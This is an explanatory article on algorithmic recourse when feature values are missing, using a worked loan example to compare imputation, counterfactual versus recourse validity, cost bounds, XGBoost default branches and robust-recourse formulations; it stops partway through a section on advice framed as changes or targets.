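# Algorithmic recourse when feature values are missing

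## What is algorithmic recourse, and what goes wrong when a feature value is missing?

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person can change to turn an unfavourable decision by a machine-learning model into a favourable one. In the usual example, a bank screens loan applications with a model, and a rejected applicant wants to know what would get the next application approved, perhaps more savings or one fewer debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, also mention pretrial bail, hiring and prescribing medication as settings where people may need such advice.

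Methods for computing the advice almost always start from a complete record of the person, but real records have gaps. If an applicant leaves the income field blank and the bank fills it with an estimate, the advice is based on that estimate and can fail for the actual applicant. Researchers noticed this problem fairly early but did little about it. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) listed missing feature values fifth among fifteen open research challenges and gave the problem one sentence of explanation. Six years later, in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) could find only one method designed for it, which Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values*.

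### Classifiers, actions and costs

A classifier is a function h that takes a person's features x (age, income, number of existing loans and so on, written as a list of numbers) and returns a class. With two classes, write +1 for the one the person wants and −1 for the other. An action a is a list of changes, one for each feature and most of them usually zero. Carrying it out turns x into x + a. Kanamori and colleagues state the standard problem of recourse as

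minimise c(a) over all actions a in A, subject to h(x + a) = +1.

Here A is the set of actions open to the person, and c(a) is the cost of action a, a number measuring the effort it takes. The solution is the lowest-cost action that would get the person a favorable decision.

Much depends on what A includes. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues distinguish features a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change, such as a birthplace. Some features can change in only one direction. Age, for example, can only increase.

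Cost is harder to define. The simplest definition adds up the sizes of the changes. Kanamori and colleagues use a measure based on percentiles. For each feature, they divide the share of the population that ranks above the person before the change by the share that ranks above them afterwards, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile then costs about 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th about 0.69, which fits the intuition that the last few places are the hardest to gain. This cost depends on where the person starts, so if the feature they have to change is the missing one, the system can't calculate the cost of the change it recommends.

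A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that the classifier places in the desired class. When x is complete, every successful action a leads to a counterfactual x′ = x + a. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, still warn against treating actions and counterfactuals as interchangeable, because a counterfactual specifies the feature values a person needs but not how to reach them. Part of their concern is that changing one feature can cause others to change, as when earning a new degree takes two years and so adds two years to a person's age. The formula x + a ignores these effects, and the work on missing values mostly accepts that simplification. This work also assumes, as Verma and colleagues note of counterfactuals in general, that the classifier will be the same when the person applies again.

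### Why values go missing, and how to fill the gaps

A feature value may be missing because the person doesn't know it or would rather not give it. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a credit applicant who submits only the basic information because of privacy concerns, lack of time, or lack of the expertise to gather the rest. Kanamori and colleagues add a reason specific to recourse: an attacker can use the advice to infer private information in the decision-maker's data, so people have grounds for disclosing less. In medicine, values are often missing because a test wasn't done. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, point to measurements that are slow, expensive or invasive, which doctors prefer to skip unless the diagnosis needs them.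 Equipment can also fail, as in the motivating example from Leofante and colleagues, where a power plant's sensor doesn't return a humidity reading. In health records, as many as 80% of the values for some examination items may be missing, according to Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*.

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. The crudest estimate is the mean of the feature over everyone who reported it. This ignores the person's other answers and, as Fan points out, makes the data look less spread out than they are. Imputation by k-nearest neighbours finds the k records most similar to the incomplete one on the features that are present and averages their values, so a 32-year-old with a master's degree gets the average income of similar people. Chained equations (MICE) make fuller use of the relations between features.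 The procedure fills every gap with a rough guess, then takes the incomplete features one at a time, predicts each from all the others, replaces the guesses with the predictions, and repeats this until the values settle. The *sklearn.impute* module in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, contains tools for all of these methods, and Leofante and colleagues took their imputers from that library.

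Used in this way, each technique fills a gap with a single number, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for each gap, producing several complete versions of the same record. The analyst works through each version separately and then combines the results, which takes more computation. According to scikit-learn's *Imputation of missing values*, it is still an open problem whether this is worthwhile for ordinary prediction when the user isn't interested in the uncertainty caused by the gaps. But that uncertainty matters to someone about to spend two years saving money based on an estimate.

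### A loan application with the income left blank

Take a lender that approves a loan if

income + 2 × savings ≥ 10,

with both amounts in units of $10,000. An applicant has savings of 1 and a true income of 4. The true score is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, which is a rejection. The applicant can change only the savings, and the cost of an action is the amount by which savings rise.

If the lender knows the income, the advice is easy to work out. The score is 4 points short and each unit of savings adds 2 points, so savings must rise by 2 units, from $10,000 to $30,000, to bring the score to exactly 10.

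Now suppose the applicant leaves the income blank. The lender knows that incomes range from 2 to 12 and that the population mean is 6. Mean imputation puts the score at 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, which is 2 short, and the smallest change that makes up the difference is to raise savings by 1. The applicant saves $10,000 more. The true score is now 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, and the application fails again.

For any imputed income m below 8, the advised rise in savings is (8 − m)/2, so each $10,000 of overestimated income lowers the advised rise by $5,000. The search picks the smallest rise that reaches the threshold, so even a small overestimate makes the advice fail. An underestimate makes the applicant save more than necessary. Had the true income been 7, the same advice would have worked, but the applicant would have saved $10,000 when $5,000 was enough.

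Kanamori and colleagues give a similar example with more features. A 32-year-old applicant earns $30,000 and has two existing loans, but the income value is missing and mean imputation fills in $66,000. The classifier rejects the applicant at either income. Based on the imputed income, the applicant is advised to close one loan, which would lead to approval at $66,000 but not at $30,000. Imputation can therefore lead to the correct prediction and still produce advice that fails.

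If the lender never learns the income, it will impute 6 again next time, find a score of 10 and grant the loan. Kanamori and colleagues regard this outcome as a failure too, even though the advice led to approval, because the loan is more than the applicant can actually repay and a default may follow. This is a good reason to judge advice by the true features even when nobody at the bank ever sees them.

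### Why it matters how the value came to be missing

Whether 6 is a sensible guess depends on who leaves the income field blank. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three mechanisms by which values go missing. X denotes the complete data, X_obs the observed part, and M the pattern of missing values.

- Values are *missing completely at random* if P(M | X) = P(M). In the words of van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, the probability of being missing "is the same for all cases". A clerk who loses every twentieth form produces gaps of this kind.
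- Values are *missing at random* if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs), so that the gaps depend only on things the system can see. Kanamori and colleagues simulate this with older people who are less willing to state their income, where age is on the form.
- Values are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the hidden values themselves, even after one takes the observed features into account. The stock example, which both Kanamori and colleagues and Fan use, is that people with high incomes decline to reveal them.

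If forms are lost completely at random, the mean income doesn't shift. An imputed income of 6 is then right on average, though still wrong for an applicant who earns 4. If older people withhold their income, the overall mean may be wrong for them, but a method that accounts for age can correct this. If people's income itself affects whether they report it, no one can tell from the observed data alone how far off the estimate is, because the incomes needed to measure the error are missing.

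The direction of the bias matters for recourse. When high earners don't disclose their incomes, the mean of the disclosed incomes is too low for them, so the advice tends to ask for more saving than they need. The error is worse when low earners withhold their incomes out of embarrassment, because their imputed incomes are too high and they get advice that asks for too little saving and fails. Fan describes the assumption that values are missing completely at random as strong and often unrealistic, so a method tested only on randomly deleted values has had a fairly easy test.

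### Two things "valid" can mean

With a complete record, a counterfactual and an action carry the same information: subtract x from x′ and the result is a. With the income missing, the system can't do the subtraction, and the word "valid", which the literature applies to both, begins to cover two separate claims. Verma and colleagues call a counterfactual valid if the classifier puts it in the desired class. Kanamori and colleagues call an action valid for x if h(x + a) = +1. Leofante and colleagues set the two side by side as criteria, with t for the desired class:

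- **C1, validity of the counterfactual:** h(x′) = t.
- **C2, validity of the recourse:** h(x + a) = t, where x is the true input, including the values the system cannot see.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that accepts an input when its two features add up to at least 4. The true input is (1, 1), but the first value is missing and is imputed as 2, so the system works from (2, 1). Adding 1 to the second feature gives (2, 2), which adds up to 4 and satisfies C1. The same change to the true input gives (1, 2), which adds up to 3 and does not satisfy C2.

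The same problem occurs in the loan example. The counterfactual has an income of 6 and savings of 2, which scores 10, so C1 holds. But the applicant's income is actually 4, so after following the advice and reaching savings of 2, they score only 8 and C2 fails. If the lender had shown them the counterfactual itself, they could at least have spotted the wrong income, but they can't spot it from an instruction to save $10,000 more.

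Checking C1 takes one run of the classifier on x′, and a decent search nearly always satisfies it. In Leofante and colleagues' experiments, nine of the ten methods always satisfied C1, but none did consistently well on C2. The system cannot check C2 directly because it doesn't have x. It can only require that the action work for a set of possible incomes, which in the strictest case is every income from 2 to 12. Still, *recourse validity* means C2, the criterion that matters to someone about to act on the advice.

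The same split affects cost. Kanamori and colleagues measure the cost of the action, which is 1 in the loan example. Leofante and colleagues' third criterion, C3, measures the distance from the true input to the counterfactual. The true input has an income of 4 and savings of 1, and the counterfactual has an income of 6 and savings of 2, so the distance is 3 if one adds up the changes. Two of those three units come from imputation error rather than effort, so cost figures from the two papers don't measure the same thing.

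### When there may be no decision to reverse

Recourse assumes an unfavourable decision. For a complete input, the desired class is the opposite of the current one, t = 1 − h(x) if the classes are 0 and 1. For an incomplete input, as Leofante and colleagues point out, h(x) is unknown, so there is no current decision for the advice to overturn. On the loan form with the income blank, the score could be anything from 4 to 14, and an applicant who earns 8 or more already qualifies.

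Béjar and colleagues define the prediction on an incomplete input as the set of all classes the model could predict once the missing values are filled in. In their example, a decision tree for dengue fever uses six measurements, two of which (neutrophil count and temperature) are missing. Whatever the missing values are, the tree predicts "dengue likely" or "dengue very likely", and a doctor may find that informative enough. The definition helps less when there are only two classes. For the blank loan form, the set contains both approval and rejection, and Béjar and colleagues set aside the case where every class is possible because they consider it uninteresting. Alternatively, they let the user name the class or classes of interest.

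Leofante and colleagues take that second option and argue for it by contrasting two cases. In the first, a lender's rule applies only to complete applications. The lender makes no decision on an incomplete one, so they conclude that a counterfactual explaining how to improve the chances of acceptance is not meaningful. In the second, a classifier estimates from temperature, atmospheric pressure, humidity and steam pressure whether a power plant's output will reach a target. The plant still has an output when the humidity sensor fails, and an operator who can see that the output is too low may set t to "target reached" and ask what to change.

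American credit rules support part of the loan argument. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a creditor that lacks enough data to decide may deny the application as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness. The model letter for that notice, the CFPB's *Sample Form C-6* (2022), lists the information the creditor needs and the date it is due, but doesn't advise the applicant to save more. The interpretation deals separately with applications that have gaps but still contain enough information for a decision.

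Even so, the verdict on loans seems too strong. Loan applicants almost certainly want approval, though it is uncertain whether a given applicant would be rejected on complete data. A lender that routinely imputes missing incomes still issues real rejections to people who would like to reverse them. Kanamori and colleagues avoid the uncertainty in their experiments by starting with people whom the classifier rejects on complete data and only then deleting values. The loan example does the same by stipulating that approval is the desired class and giving the applicant a true score of 6, which guarantees that there is a rejection to reverse. A lender that sees only the form with the income left blank can't tell this applicant from one who earns 9 and needs no advice.

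## Why is it not enough to fill in the missing value and proceed as usual?

Single imputation estimates the missing value, and an ordinary recourse method then looks for the least-cost action as if the record had been complete. This approach is appealing because any existing recourse method can do the search without modification, and because even crude estimates often work well for prediction, which is what most machine-learning practitioners use imputation for.

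*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) proves that filling the gaps with a constant, such as the mean, leads to the best possible predictions as the training data grow without limit. The proof assumes that the learning method is flexible enough, that whether a value is missing depends only on observed features, and that the same constant is used in training and in use. Roughly, the model can learn to treat the constant as a code for "missing". In experiments for *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets at random and compared four imputers, from the mean to a method based on random forests. Better imputers tended to improve predictions, but the effect was barely noticeable for the strongest predictor.

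The model must be trained with the same constant, because a model trained on complete records hasn't learned that the constant marks a missing value. Single imputation can go wrong even for prediction, as an example from Josse and colleagues shows. A feature X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is X² plus noise. When X is missing, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3, but plugging the mean of X into the complete-data model gives (1/2)² = 1/4.

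Recourse is also more sensitive to imputation error than prediction is. An imputation error changes a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. In the loan example, where the lender approves if income + 2 × savings ≥ 10, overstating income by 2 changes the decision only for applicants with true scores from 8 up to 10. An applicant with a score of 3 is rejected either way. Most people are some distance from the threshold, which makes their predictions less sensitive to imputation error. Recourse moves every applicant to the threshold, where even a small error can change the decision.

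### The cheapest action leaves no margin

The action that requires the least effort takes an applicant only as far as the decision boundary. If an action took the applicant's score past the threshold, the applicant could make every change slightly smaller and still get the loan with less effort.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) proves a general version of this. For any distance ε > 0, the applicant's least-cost action fails for some possible person within ε of the applicant. The theorem assumes that larger changes cost strictly more and that anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller version of it. It also has a condition on how features affect one another, which holds automatically if they don't. The proof is by contradiction. If the action worked for everyone within ε, the applicant could do slightly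 less of it and still succeed, so it would not be the least-cost action.

However, the theorem only shows that *some* nearby person fails. In the proof, this person differs from the applicant in a feature that the action changes, which need not be the missing one. The effect of an error in the missing feature depends on how that feature enters the score. The derivation below covers the easiest case, a linear classifier, and is not a result from the literature.

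Let the score be f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D, with approval when f(x) ≥ b. Feature j is missing. Its true value is x_j, the imputed value is m, and x̂ is the record with m filled in. Assume that:

- the classifier rejects x̂, so there is some advice to give;
- changes can be of any size, so the least-cost action â lands exactly on the boundary and f(x̂ + â) = b;
- the applicant adds â to their true features, and the classifier stays the same.

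The true and imputed records differ only in feature j, so

f(x + â) = b − w_j(m − x_j).

The action works on the true input exactly when w_j(m − x_j) ≤ 0, that is, when imputation did not inflate the missing feature's contribution to the score. The advice therefore fails if the imputed value is too high for a feature with a positive weight, such as income, or too low for one with a negative weight, such as debt. With several missing features, the errors add together, so they may cancel out. In the loan example, the formula gives 10 − 1 × (6 − 4) = 8, the same failing score as before.

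If the imputed value is equally likely to be too high or too low, and is almost never exactly right, the advice fails about half the time, regardless of the size of the errors. An imputer that is typically off by $2,000 produces failing advice as often as one that is typically off by $20,000, although the applicant misses the threshold by less.

Half is slightly optimistic, because the people who need advice are not a random sample. Suppose that, among applicants with savings of 1, incomes are symmetric around the imputed value of 6, and a quarter of these applicants earn 8 or more and so already qualify. The advice fails for those who earn less than 6, who are half of the whole group but two thirds of those who need advice. A more accurate imputer lowers this share towards one half, but under these assumptions it can't go below that. The figures from Leofante and colleagues for a method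 that only minimises cost fit this pattern. On the power-plant data with two values missing, its advice worked 23% of the time after mean imputation and 51% after MICE.

### What a margin would buy

The argument fails if the action overshoots the threshold. Suppose the applicant can save only in steps of $10,000 and the imputed income is 7. The score is then 1 short. Half a step would be enough, but the applicant has to take a full step, which raises the score on the imputed record to 11. With this margin of 1, the action still works if the imputed income is too high by up to $10,000. Advice to close a loan can overshoot in the same way, because a loan can't be partly closed.

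A system can also build in a margin on purpose. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) calculated how large this margin must be for a related problem, in which people carry out advice imprecisely. For example, someone told to get a $500 raise may get $499.95. The researchers found that under normally distributed noise, advice that stops at the boundary fails half the time, and the failure rate falls as the target score rises.

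Their formula adapts easily to a missing value. If the imputation error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the advice aims for a score s above the threshold, the failure rate is

1 − Φ(s / (|w_j|σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At s = 0 this is one half whatever σ is. At any positive s, a smaller σ lowers the failure rate, so imputation accuracy matters for validity once there is a margin for it to work with.

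But margins require applicants to do much more. If σ = 2 in the loan example, an error of $20,000, s has to be about 3.3 to get the failure rate down to 5%. Each unit of savings adds 2 points, so the applicant has to save roughly $16,500 on top of the $10,000 already advised. With the income known, $20,000 in total would have been enough.

### Advice that is too cheap, and imputation that flips the decision

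Kanamori and colleagues make two remarks that hold for any classifier. Let a* be the least-cost action on the true record x, and let â be the least-cost action on the imputed record x̂.

Their Remark 1 is that, for people whom the classifier rejects on both records, â is not valid for x if it costs less than a*. This follows from the definition of a* as the cheapest action that works. In the loan example a* costs 2 and â costs 1, so â must fail. The converse doesn't hold in general. An action that costs more than a* can also fail, because its changes may do little for the true record. The remark can't be used as a check in practice, since computing the cost of a* requires the missing value.

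Remark 2 covers the cases where imputation changes the prediction. If the classifier rejects x but accepts x̂, the lowest-cost action for the imputed record is to do nothing, which leaves the applicant rejected. For example, an applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 has a true score of 8 but an imputed score of 10, so the system recommends no change. If the classifier instead accepts x but rejects x̂, the system recommends a change even though the best action, a*, is to do nothing. An applicant with an income of 9 and savings of 1 has a true score of 11 but an imputed score of 8, so the system tells them to save another $10,000 when they already qualify.

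### How far apart the two actions can be

Validity is a yes-or-no matter. Kanamori and colleagues also asked how different the advice itself becomes, and their Proposition 1 answers this for a linear classifier under strong assumptions. Every feature may move by any amount, the cost is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the action, and one feature d is missing and filled in with its population mean μ_d. Then

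E[‖â − a*‖²] ≤ (1/‖β‖²) × (β_d² σ_d² + γ p_conf).

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the two actions, averaged over the population. On the right:

- β is the list of the classifier's weights, β_d is the weight of the missing feature, and ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights;
- σ_d² is the variance of the missing feature;
- p_conf is the probability that imputation flips the prediction;
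- γ is the average squared score f(x)² among the people whose prediction flips, with the score measured from the threshold.

The proof starts from a known formula for the least-cost action. For a rejected applicant, this action is the perpendicular move to the boundary, a* = −(f(x)/‖β‖²)β, and for an accepted applicant it is zero. If the classifier rejects both x and x̂, the two actions point the same way and differ only in length, so the squared gap between them is β_d²(x_d − μ_d)²/‖β‖². If it rejects x and accepts x̂, then â is zero and the squared gap is f(x)²/‖β‖². If it accepts x and rejects x̂, the squared gap is f(x̂)²/‖β‖², which is at most the sum of the other two expressions. If it accepts both, there is no gap. Averaging over the four cases gives the bound.

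The loan example belongs to the first case. The weights are (1, 2), the true income is 4 and the imputed income is 6, so the squared gap is

1² × (4 − 6)² / (1² + 2²) = 4/5 = 0.8.

One can check this by writing out the actions. The true score is 4 short of the threshold, so a* = (0.8, 1.6), a rise of $8,000 in income and $16,000 in savings. The imputed score is 2 short, so â = (0.4, 0.8). The difference is (0.4, 0.8), and 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. (If only savings can move, as in the original example, the actions are 2 and 1 and the squared gap is 1.)

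Kanamori and colleagues read the proposition as a warning that advice based on imputed values may be far from the best advice, particularly when the missing feature varies a lot or imputation often flips the prediction. An upper bound can't really establish that, since it only limits how large the gap can get, and the actual gap could still be small. The exact expression for the first case is better evidence.

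The bound is also looser than necessary. The length of the least-cost action is the applicant's shortfall divided by ‖β‖, with the shortfall counted as zero for anyone already accepted. Imputation changes the score by β_d(μ_d − x_d), and the shortfall can't change by more than the score does. So the squared distance between the actions is at most β_d²(x_d − μ_d)²/‖β‖² in all four cases, and the term γ p_conf is unnecessary. In this setting, flipped predictions don't increase the worst-case distance, even though they are very bad for validity.

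### What a better imputer can and can't do

Mean imputation is an easy target, so it is natural to ask whether a better method would rescue the approach. Proposition 4 in the same paper extends the bound to any imputation function. The variance σ_d² gives way to the imputer's mean squared error, and everything else stays the same. If the imputer is right on average, that error equals

σ_d² + σ_imp² − 2 Cov,

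where σ_imp² is the variance of the imputed values and Cov is their covariance with the true values. Under mean imputation every applicant gets the same value, so the last two terms are zero and Proposition 1 comes back.

An imputer therefore has a lower mean squared error than filling in the mean only if twice the covariance between its estimates and the true values exceeds the variance of its estimates. A good regression on the other features will meet this condition. If its estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the true values, the error is 36% lower than with the mean. Estimates that vary from person to person without following the true values increase the error, and drawing a value at random from the population, ignoring the applicant's other answers, doubles it.

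Better imputation brings the advice closer to the best advice, but it doesn't necessarily make the advice work more often, because the distance between the actions is the same for errors in either direction. If the lender had imputed an income of 2 instead of 6, the squared gap would still have been 0.8, but the applicant would have ended up with a score of 12 and an approved loan. Without a margin, validity depends on the sign of the error. The sign is right every time only if the imputer always errs on the low side, and an imputer designed to do that is no longer designed to estimate the value.

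### Models that need no imputation

Some classifiers accept records with missing values, so nothing has to be filled in before prediction. The best-known example is XGBoost, a library that builds many small decision trees and adds up their outputs. Chen and Guestrin (2016) explain in *XGBoost* that each branching point in a tree sends a record left or right according to a feature's value, or in a default direction if that value is missing. To choose the default during training, the algorithm tries sending all the records missing that value right, then all of them left, and keeps whichever direction improves the fit more.

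This applies only to the library's trees. According to XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its linear models treat missing values as zeros, which is a form of single imputation. If a missing income were set to zero, the applicant would have to save far too much. *To impute or not to impute* (2025) cites this behaviour when it warns that a model's automatic handling of missing values can introduce bias if nobody reviews how it works.

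Default directions don't solve the recourse problem either. Suppose a single tree splits on whether income is at least 5 and sends missing incomes down the high-income branch. Applicants on that branch need savings of at least 2 for approval, while those on the low-income branch need 3. An applicant with savings of 1 and a blank income field gets the advice to save $10,000 more, which would bring them to 2. But their true income is 4, so they would need 3 if the form were complete. Following the default direction amounted to guessing that their income was at least 5. With many trees, one may send the missing value down its high-income branch while another sends it down its low-income branch, and there may be no actual income that matches both.

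Kanamori and colleagues tested this by training XGBoost classifiers, deleting between zero and four values at random from each test record, and computing the least-cost action for the incomplete record without imputation. They then checked whether the action was valid for the complete record. On every dataset, the share of valid actions fell significantly as the number of missing values rose, and so did a score for how well the directions of the advised changes agreed with those of the best action.

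One example uses a credit dataset with 23 features, published by the scoring company FICO, and a record missing only the value of *PercentInstallTrades*. On the complete record, the best action is to raise the applicant's external risk estimate (a kind of credit score) by 20 points, at a cost of 1.35. With the value removed, the advice becomes four changes with a total cost of 1.14, which fail on the complete record, as any action with a cost that low must by Remark 1. One of the four changes lowers the external risk estimate by 6 points, although the best action is to raise it and change nothing else. Neither piece of advice is very practical, since people can't set their own credit scores, but the example shows how much one missing value can change the advice.

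The experiment may somewhat understate XGBoost's performance, because Kanamori and colleagues describe deleting values from the test records, not from the training data. When a feature has no gaps in training, both default directions fit the training data equally well. A lender whose past applications also had blank income fields would get more sensible defaults. But each default would still be a single guess for everyone who reaches the same branching point, and the tree example above fails even with a perfectly trained default.

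If a lender's model makes real decisions on incomplete forms, advice that gets such a form approved is useful, and the lender can defend it better than one whose rule is undefined for incomplete forms. But the approval depends on the field staying blank. If the lender checks the applicant's income before paying out the loan, it will judge the applicant on the true value, and the amount the applicant saved on its advice may not be enough.

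## In what sense is a missing value a case of robustness to input changes?

Even when no values are missing, recourse can fail because the lender retrains its model or the applicant saves slightly less than advised. Researchers on robust recourse look for advice that stays valid when the input, the model or the execution of the advice varies within a stated set. A wrongly imputed income seems to be another variation in the input. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, sort this research into four kinds. In their definitions, h is the classifier and x′ is a counterfactual for the person x.

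- *Model changes:* if the model changes slightly from h to h′, for example through retraining, x′ must keep its class, so h′(x′) = h(x′).
- *Model multiplicity:* several models may be about equally accurate and still disagree about a person. The counterfactual x′ must be valid for some subset of them.
- *Noisy execution:* if the person ends up at x′ + σ instead of x′, and σ is small, the class must stay the same, so h(x′ + σ) = h(x′).
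- *Input changes:* if two people x₁ and x₂ are similar and in the same class, their counterfactuals x₁′ and x₂′ must also be similar.

Of the 35 methods Jiang and colleagues list, 18 deal with model changes, 9 with noisy execution, 5 with input changes and 3 with model multiplicity. They discuss missing values in only two sentences, in the part on input changes. They describe missing values as a special case in which the inputs x₁ and x₂ differ only in the missing features, and add that counterfactuals should ideally be valid for any values of those features.

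These two sentences describe different properties. The definition of input changes concerns whether two explanations are similar, while the ideal concerns whether the advice works. Researchers have used "input robustness" and similar names for both, but only the second is much use to an applicant who left the income blank.

### Similar advice and advice that works

Stability, which means that similar people receive similar explanations, is studied partly because of fairness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models whose recourse appears to require similar amounts of change from a protected group, such as women, and from everyone else. Slightly altering the unprotected group's records makes the same search find recourse that requires 2 to 20 times less change. In their loan example, altering a man's age by half a year gets him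 advice that requires much less change. The trick works because many search methods descend to the nearest local minimum, and a small difference in the starting point can lead to a different one.

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, define stability more exactly. They require that any two inputs of the same class that are less than ε apart get counterfactuals at most k times as far apart as the inputs. They show that a method returning only the nearest counterfactual can't always meet this condition. Suppose the classifier rejects everyone inside a circle of radius r. Two people just either side of the centre are almost identical, but their nearest counterfactuals are on opposite sides of the circle, 2r apart. Leofante and Potyka therefore propose returning several diverse counterfactuals instead of one.

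Stability is almost worthless when values are missing. Two applicants might both have savings of 1 and leave their income blank, though one earns 4 and the other 5. Their forms are identical, so any deterministic method gives them identical advice. If the method imputes an income of 6, it tells both to save 1 more. The distance between their counterfactuals is then zero, which is perfect stability. But after they save the extra 1, their true scores are 8 and 9, and the lender rejects them both.

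Advice can also be valid without being stable. Suppose both people in the circle example are within δ of the centre. Moving slightly more than r + δ in any direction takes either of them out of the circle. A method that sent one of them that far east and the other that far west would be very unstable, but each piece of advice would work for both people.

The property that missing values call for is the validity of a single action over a set of possible inputs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define it for a set B(x) of people who resemble the applicant. If features don't affect one another, an action a is robust in their sense when

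h(x′ + a) = +1 for every x′ in B(x),

where x′ now stands for a possible person, not a counterfactual. They assume that B(x) contains the applicant's true features, or plausible future ones. Their example is an applicant who saves the amount the bank asked for but whose working hours have meanwhile fallen slightly, so that the classifier still predicts a default.

They also relate this kind of validity to stability of cost, meaning that similar people face similar minimum costs. If someone in B(x) has no recourse, no single action can work for the whole set. If a robust action does exist, and everyone has the same actions available at the same costs, then the minimum cost for anyone else in B(x) differs from the applicant's by at most the cost of that action. This connection is fairly loose, and stable costs don't guarantee valid advice.

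Jiang and colleagues list the paper by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues under noisy execution, although given the discussion above one would expect to find it under input changes. In *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023) put the same paper under "robustness to input perturbations", next to work on stability, and keep a separate category for changes to the counterfactual itself. In the earlier *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) complained about the lack of agreement on what robustness means and settled on a definition in which explanations "remain same (or similar)", which is stability.

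There is a good reason for the confusion over where to file the paper. If the advice is a change to add, then

(x + Δ) + a = (x + a) + Δ,

so an error Δ in the starting point has exactly the same effect as an error Δ in carrying out the advice. In the loan example, Δ = (−2, 0), and the applicant ends up at (4, 2), just like someone who aimed for (6, 2) and fell $20,000 short on income. A missing value is therefore formally a case of noisy execution too, except that the noise affects only the missing features and there is no reason for it to be small.

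### A small ball and a long slab

In most work on robustness to small perturbations, the set of possible inputs is a ball around a known point,

B(x) = {x + Δ : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε}.

Every feature may be slightly wrong, and none may be very wrong. For an incomplete instance x̃, the corresponding set is the imputation space I(x̃), which contains every complete record that agrees with the observed values. It is a slab with no thickness in the observed features and the full width of the range in the missing ones. With only the income missing, it is a line segment: savings of exactly 1 and any income from 2 to 12. Putting the slab in place of the ball gives the strict requirement that an action be valid under every imputation,

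h(x̂ + a) = +1 for every x̂ in I(x̃).

This formula contains no imputed value. A system that uses a ball still has to guess the income to set the ball's centre, so its advice depends on the guess.

The more serious difference is the size of the uncertainty. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure ε in standard deviations of the features and test values from 0.001 to 0.5. They regard 0.1 as significant uncertainty and 0.5 as very large. In one of their datasets the standard deviation of age is 13.6 years, so these two values allow errors of about 1.4 and 6.8 years. If age were missing and the applicant could be anywhere from 20 to 65, a ball centred on the middle of that range would need a radius of 22.5 years, or about 1.65 standard deviations, to cover every possible age.

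A guarantee for a small ball doesn't extend to points outside it. For a linear classifier, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that robust advice is the same as ordinary advice for a higher threshold. With independent features and Euclidean distance, the threshold rises by ε times the length of the weight vector. In the loan example the weights are 1 and 2, so the length is √5, or about 2.24. Suppose the lender imputes an income of 6 and protects the advice against errors of up to 0.5, or $5,000. The threshold then rises from 10 to about 11.1, and the applicant has to raise savings by 1.56 instead of 1. But the imputed income was too high by 2, which is more than the 0.5 the guarantee covers, so the true score is only 9.1 and the lender rejects the application.

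Making the ball big enough to cover the slab is wasteful. The smallest one has its centre at an income of 7 and a radius of 5. The threshold then rises by about 11.2, and the applicant has to raise savings by 6.1, or $61,000. A rise of 3 would have been enough for every income from 2 to 12, since even the lowest income gives 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The extra $31,000 protects the applicant against errors in their savings, which are on the form. (The ball even includes someone with savings of minus $40,000.)

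With more complicated classifiers, the system also has to search the set for the person for whom the advice works worst, and this search can fail. In the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, it was reliable for linear models at every ε. For neural networks, some of the supposedly robust advice failed within the stated radius when ε was 0.1 or 0.5, since the search can stop at a point that is only locally the worst. A slab is much longer than these balls but has the advantage of fewer dimensions. With one missing value it is a line, however many features the form has.

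Their more refined version of the ball doesn't fit missing values either. It takes account of causal links, so a perturbation that raises someone's income also raises their savings, and the set extends towards people who have more of both. That makes sense if the applicant's circumstances might change, but not if the income field is blank and the lender can already see the savings figure, because finding out the income wouldn't alter that figure.

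Methods for other kinds of robustness may still help in practice. Leofante and colleagues thought they might, because the two problems are similar, and tested several methods built for model changes. These methods tend to put the counterfactual further past the threshold, and any margin absorbs some imputation error. But their guarantees cover changes in the model's weights, so the applicant can't use them to work out how large an error in income would make the advice fail.

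### Advice as a change or as a target

So far the advice has been to change savings by a set amount, raising them by 2. It could instead be to reach a target, savings of 3. These are the same instruction for an applicant whose savings are known to be 1, but not for one whose savings are unknown.

Suppose the form gives the income as 4 but leaves savings blank. The advice "raise savings by 2" works only if the applicant already has savings of at least 1, whereas "reach savings of 3" works whatever the applicant has now, because 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

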